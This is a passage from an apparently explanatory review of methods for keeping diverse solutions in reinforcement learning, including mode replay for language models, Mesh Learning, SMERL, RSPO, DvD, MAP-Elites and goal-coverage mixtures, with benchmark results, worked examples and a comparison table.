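| Dr. GRPO | 44% | 0.004 |
| RLEP-Dr, replaying the model's own successes | 58% | 0.133 |
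| Re:Dr with one stored mode | 71% | 0.218 |
| Re:Dr | 80% | 0.372 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives Re:Dr's average pass@8 as 75%.) Storing a single success per problem provides more than half of the gain in diversity. One stored answer can't preserve two solutions to the same problem, but the tests use new problems, and the first successes stored for different training problems may together teach the model several kinds of solution.

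RLEP-Dr also reduces its replay strength as the model solves a problem more often, so its lower diversity isn't due to frequency alone. A cleaner test changed only the weights within mode replay. Equal weights gave 0.32 more distinct correct modes per eight answers than frequency-based weights, with no detectable difference in pass@8.

Replay also helped larger models, though often by less. In models with three billion parameters, Re:Max raised average PCMD by 0.088 and pass@8 by 15 percentage points over MaxRL. In models with seven billion, it raised average pass@8 on four tasks from 45% to 79%, but made almost no difference on meal planning. The researchers trained only one pair of models per task at that size.

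The extra modes helped when the task changed. The researchers took four correct answers to a problem, then withdrew one option, such as a colour or an ingredient. The chance that at least one answer was still valid was 20 percentage points higher with Re:Dr than with Dr. GRPO on graph colouring, and 8 to 10 points higher on Countdown, Python and meal planning. On the algebra task, where Re:Dr had preserved almost no variety, the gain was only 0.1 points.

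A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model sometimes works better than replay. On meal planning, where the starting model already gave varied answers, a strong penalty produced a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 83%, compared with 0.56 and 80% for Re:Dr. On the algebra task, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 21%, while Re:Dr reached 82%.

### Replay depends on the checker

Mode replay needs a rule that assigns every correct answer to a mode and takes little enough compute to run throughout training. If a checker tests only the final answer to a mathematics problem, all correct derivations count as one mode, and the memory stores just one of them.

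Replay can still help in that case by preserving a success. Re:Dr had a higher pass@32 than Dr. GRPO on each of six mathematics benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, for example, the starting model scored 62.8%, Dr. GRPO 54.6% and Re:Dr 62.0%. Adding replay to MaxRL made little difference on the four benchmarks where the researchers tried it, because MaxRL alone had already kept most of the starting model's pass@32.

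d'Aliberti and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge which answers share a mode in more open-ended tasks. The memory would then depend on that model's judgement. If it treated a change of wording as a new method, replay would preserve the wording.

### Suggesting methods before the model answers

Mesh Learning, which Huang and colleagues developed to prevent crashes in accuracy, tries to create variety as well as preserve it. Before training, a separate language model, called the coach, writes four short descriptions of different ways to approach each problem. Each description names a method but contains no calculations or answers. During training, the model is given each description in turn, considers whether the method applies, and then answers the problem. During testing, it receives no descriptions and has to propose a method itself.

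The second part of Mesh Learning is a balancing term. For each method, the algorithm measures how much the average log-probability of its correct answers has grown since the start of training. It applies a softmax to these growth figures and penalises the result for differing from an even split. With m methods, the term pushes each method's log-probability down in proportion to

(its softmax share) − 1/m.

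Suppose the log-probability of one method has grown by 2 and those of three others haven't changed. The softmax shares are 71% for the first and about 10% for each of the others, so the term holds back the first method and raises the rest. If all four had grown by 2, the term would have no effect, because it balances growth rather than the probabilities. A method that started out 19 times as likely as another can keep that lead, but the term resists any increase in it.

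Measuring growth also avoids two problems with length. Long answers have lower total probabilities because they contain more tokens, so balancing the totals would treat them unfairly. Dividing by length would let the model improve its score by adding predictable filler.

Mesh Learning had the highest accuracy on all four benchmarks with both Qwen models tested. With Qwen3-4B, it solved 56.7% of the 2026 AIME problems on average, compared with 43.3% for the next-best methods. GRPO with the coach's descriptions but no balancing term also scored 43.3%. The gains were smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, between 1.6 and 3.4 percentage points. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B scored 56.4% with Mesh Learning and 52.2% with DAPO.

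The descriptions can introduce a method that the model would rarely choose unprompted. This may work because a model can often complete a kind of solution that it now rarely begins on its own, as Zhou and Li's Countdown experiment showed. But the coach has to be able to describe a suitable method, and the model has to carry it out correctly at least occasionally, because the balancing term uses only correct answers and can't strengthen a method that always fails.

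### One network with several behaviours

A single network can also hold several behaviours if an extra input selects which one to use. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL). At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a random number z, called a latent variable, and gives it to the policy along with the current state. z stays the same for the whole episode, so the policy can learn a different behaviour for each value.

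A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The agent earns a bonus proportional to

ln q(z|s) − ln p(z),

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct value in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that value. Suppose z can be 1 or 2 in the corridor. If the agent goes left for both values, the discriminator can only guess, so the bonus is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0. If the agent goes left for 1 and right for 2, every square away from the start reveals the value, and the bonus there is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69.

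The agent receives the bonus only in episodes whose return is within a chosen tolerance of the best return. Without this condition, it could earn bonuses for behaviours that are easy to recognise but don't solve the task. The researchers estimate the best return by first training an ordinary agent.

Kumar and colleagues trained simulated robots in normal conditions and then tested them with an obstacle in the way, a sudden force on a joint, or motors that stopped working. Each trained agent had five behaviours, tried each once in the altered environment, and kept the one with the highest return.

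SMERL did at least as well as soft actor-critic in every type of test, whether soft actor-critic had one policy or five. But giving the diversity bonus in every episode, regardless of return, worked better than SMERL for a walking robot with failed motors. All methods failed in most tests when the changes were very large.

The returns of the five behaviours on one task show why it helps to keep several. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

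| Force on the joint | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 | Behaviour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |

Behaviour 3 performed worst in normal conditions but best under a force of 500. An agent that kept only its best behaviour from training would have kept behaviour 5 and discarded behaviour 3.

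The theory behind SMERL covers a narrower set of changes, those where the best policy for the altered environment was already nearly optimal in the original one and behaves the same way in both. Bricking up one end of the corridor meets this condition, because walking to the other end was equally good before and still works. The theory does not cover changes that require an entirely new skill.

### Searching for a policy unlike the earlier ones

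Separate networks avoid interference between behaviours, but training several networks from scratch doesn't guarantee that they will learn different behaviours. In the corridor, two independent agents choose the same end half the time. When one behaviour is much easier to find, almost all agents will choose it.

*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) presents reward-switching policy optimisation (RSPO), which trains policies one at a time and pushes each new one away from the earlier ones. The first policy trains normally. When a later policy completes an episode, the algorithm calculates how unlikely its actions would have been under each earlier policy π by summing −ln π(a|s) over the episode. If every sum reaches a chosen threshold, the new policy learns from the task's reward. Otherwise, the algorithm ignores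 that reward and gives a bonus for actions that would be rare under the earlier policies whose sums fell short.

Suppose the first policy moves left with probability 0.95 on every square. A direct walk to the left end has a sum of −3 ln 0.95 = 0.15, and a direct walk to the right end has a sum of −3 ln 0.05 = 9.0. With a threshold of 5, only the walk to the right earns the task's reward, so the second policy learns to go right.

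In one test, an agent could reach any of four landmarks. RSPO found all four with its first four policies, even when the landmarks were placed randomly. In the hardest version, the landmarks with higher rewards were much smaller, and only RSPO learned to reach the smallest and most valuable one. Pushing a policy away from solutions already found can therefore also lead to a better one.

RSPO also did this in a two-player game where the players can eat apples safely or hunt a monster together. Hunting together earns more reward, but a player who meets the monster alone is penalised. Ordinary policy-gradient training found only the apple strategy, even after 20 restarts. RSPO also found strategies in which the players wait for the monster together, and the best strategy, in which they chase it together.

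RSPO can find strategies with very different returns because, unlike SMERL, it doesn't require a new policy to match the best known return. Some of these strategies may perform too poorly to be useful.

### Training a varied population together

Diversity via Determinants (DvD), by Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, trains several policies at once and gives the whole group a diversity score. It describes each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states. The similarity of two policies is

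exp(−d²/(2l²)),

where d is the distance between their descriptions and l sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical policies have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0. The algorithm puts these values in a matrix and uses its determinant as the score.

For two policies with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². In a larger group, it is zero whenever two policies are identical, however different the others are. The average distance can still be positive in that case, as two groups of three policies show when l = 1.

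| Group | Similarities between pairs | Average distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies and one very different policy | 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.07 | 0.02 |
| Three moderately different policies | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.50 |

Rewarding the average distance would favour the first group, although one of its policies is almost redundant. The determinant favours the second.

DvD adds the diversity score to the policies' total reward. Too much weight on diversity can spoil good policies, so the algorithm switches between no weight and a fixed positive weight, and learns which one improves reward more often.

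### Keeping the best solution of each type

Quality-diversity search methods look for many good solutions of different kinds. The best-known example, MAP-Elites, starts with a grid whose cells represent types of behaviour. For a walking robot, one axis of the grid might show how fast it moves and the other how high it lifts its legs. The algorithm picks a stored solution, changes it at random and tests the result. It then stores the new solution in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

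Solutions compete only within a cell. If the corridor's grid has one cell for each end, a route worth 0.9 on the left survives even when the algorithm finds one worth 1 on the right. Parker-Holder and colleagues explain that this also prevents policies from switching between the same behaviours without improving, which is a problem in other population methods.

Zhou and colleagues cite *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, as an example of using varied behaviours to adapt quickly. In that work, many ways of walking were stored in a grid, so when damage made a robot's usual gait fail, it could try others instead of learning to walk again.

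The main weakness is that someone has to choose the grid. A grid based only on the number of steps would keep both a three-step route and a five-step route in the corridor, even if they led to the same end.

### Lowering the reward at familiar goals

*Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Saket and Raghuveer, 2025) builds a mixture of policies that spreads its visits across all the states that earn reward. Before each episode, the agent draws one policy from the mixture and follows it to the end. Each policy can favour a single goal, because the variety comes from the mixture.

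The algorithm first explores to find some goals. Then, in each round, it estimates d(s), the discounted share of time that the current mixture spends at goal s, and trains a new policy with a reward of 1 − d(s) at each goal and 0 elsewhere. It adds this policy to the mixture and reduces the weights of the older ones. Goals that the mixture already spends more time at therefore give less reward in the next round, but states that aren't goals give no reward even when they are new.

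Suppose the agent stays at whichever end of the corridor it reaches, and the few steps it takes to get there don't count. If the first policy goes left, the left end is then worth 0 and the right end 1, so the second policy goes right. The second policy gets a weight of 2/3, so the left end is worth more in the third round. The left end's share of the mixture goes from 100% to 33%, then 67%, 40% and 60%, gradually approaching 50%.

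These rounds maximise the sum of d(s) − d(s)²/2 over all goals. The first term rewards time spent at goals, and the second penalises spending it all at one. Maximising this sum can slightly reduce return. If the right end were four steps away instead of three and γ = 0.9, the mixture that maximises the sum would still go right in 48% of episodes, although always going left would earn about 5% more.

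Singh and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches the best value of this objective. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, down to a level set by the errors in estimating d(s) and training each policy. The proof assumes that the collected data covers every state and action a good policy might need, so it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will discover a distant goal.

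In four simulated robot tasks, the algorithm matched the best return among the methods it was compared with and spread its visits widely over the goals. But training a new policy in every round takes more computation. The algorithm also treats two routes to the same goal as one behaviour, because it counts only the goals.

### When the differences are superficial

A method that rewards difference may produce policies that differ in ways nobody cares about. In the RSPO example, lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 would let the second policy take one step right, turn round and walk to the left end. This walk has a sum of 3.2, so it would count as new even though it ends in the same place. DvD can also count two agents as different because they would act differently on squares neither visits, if those squares are in its sample.

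Zhou and colleagues found that several methods often produced very similar movements in simulated robots, despite diversity scores above zero. On a humanoid robot task, restarting ordinary training gave a DvD score of 0.965 out of 1, which left almost no room for the score to show an improvement. For a battle in the computer game StarCraft II, the researchers judged by eye how many of four policies used different strategies. They counted four for RSPO and two or three for the other methods. These counts are closer to what a person would mean by different strategies, but they are harder to reproduce.

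In the monster game, the players can wait for the monster in many places, and a bonus for unusual actions alone led RSPO only to more strategies that differed in where the players waited. RSPO found the chase only after the researchers added a second bonus for rewards that a model trained on the earlier policies failed to predict.

### More policies than solutions

Asking for more behaviours than the task has can make the extra ones worse. Suppose RSPO has found one policy for each end of the corridor, each moving toward its end 95% of the time, and the threshold is 5. To meet the threshold for both, a third policy must take at least two steps away from the end it finally reaches, so its fastest successful walk takes seven steps instead of three.

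In their main theorem for DvD, Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight on diversity, the best possible group contains only distinct optimal policies, provided the task has at least as many optimal policies as the group has members. If it has fewer, either two members are identical, which makes the diversity score zero, or at least one is worse than optimal.

In SMERL, the tolerance limits how much return a policy can give up for diversity. With γ = 0.9, a five-step walk in the corridor returns 0.15 less than a direct one, so a tolerance of 0.1 would rule out such detours. Some values of z would then have to share a route. Mode replay has no target number of modes, so it fills only two places in memory when a problem has two solutions.

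### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What decides whether behaviours differ | Where the behaviours are kept | Can it search for new ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re:Max and Re:Dr | A program that labels correct answers | One network, trained with stored examples | No, it keeps what ordinary sampling finds |
| Mesh Learning | The coach's list of methods | One network | Yes, among methods the coach suggests |
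| SMERL | A discriminator that sees the visited states | One network with a latent variable | Yes, if their return is near the best |
| RSPO | How unlikely the actions are under earlier policies | One network per behaviour | Yes |
| DvD | Actions in a sample of states | One network per behaviour | Yes |
| MAP-Elites | A grid chosen by a person | One stored solution per cell | Yes, by random changes |
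| Goal coverage | Which rewarded state the agent reaches | A mixture of policies | Yes, through a separate exploration stage |

Mode replay is the best-supported choice when a program can recognise each solution and the model already finds several. In the runs that d'Aliberti and colleagues timed, it added 2.4% to training time, and the stored answers took up less than half a megabyte. Keeping a separate language model for each behaviour would take up gigabytes per model.

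Separate policies are more practical for small robot controllers, which take fewer resources to copy, especially when the robot can safely test several policies after something changes. If a person can say in advance which differences matter, MAP-Elites lets them specify those differences explicitly. RSPO needs no such description, but someone should check that the policies it finds use different strategies.

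The two approaches could be combined for language models. Method descriptions would help the model find solutions it rarely tries, and replay would keep those solutions once the checker accepted them.
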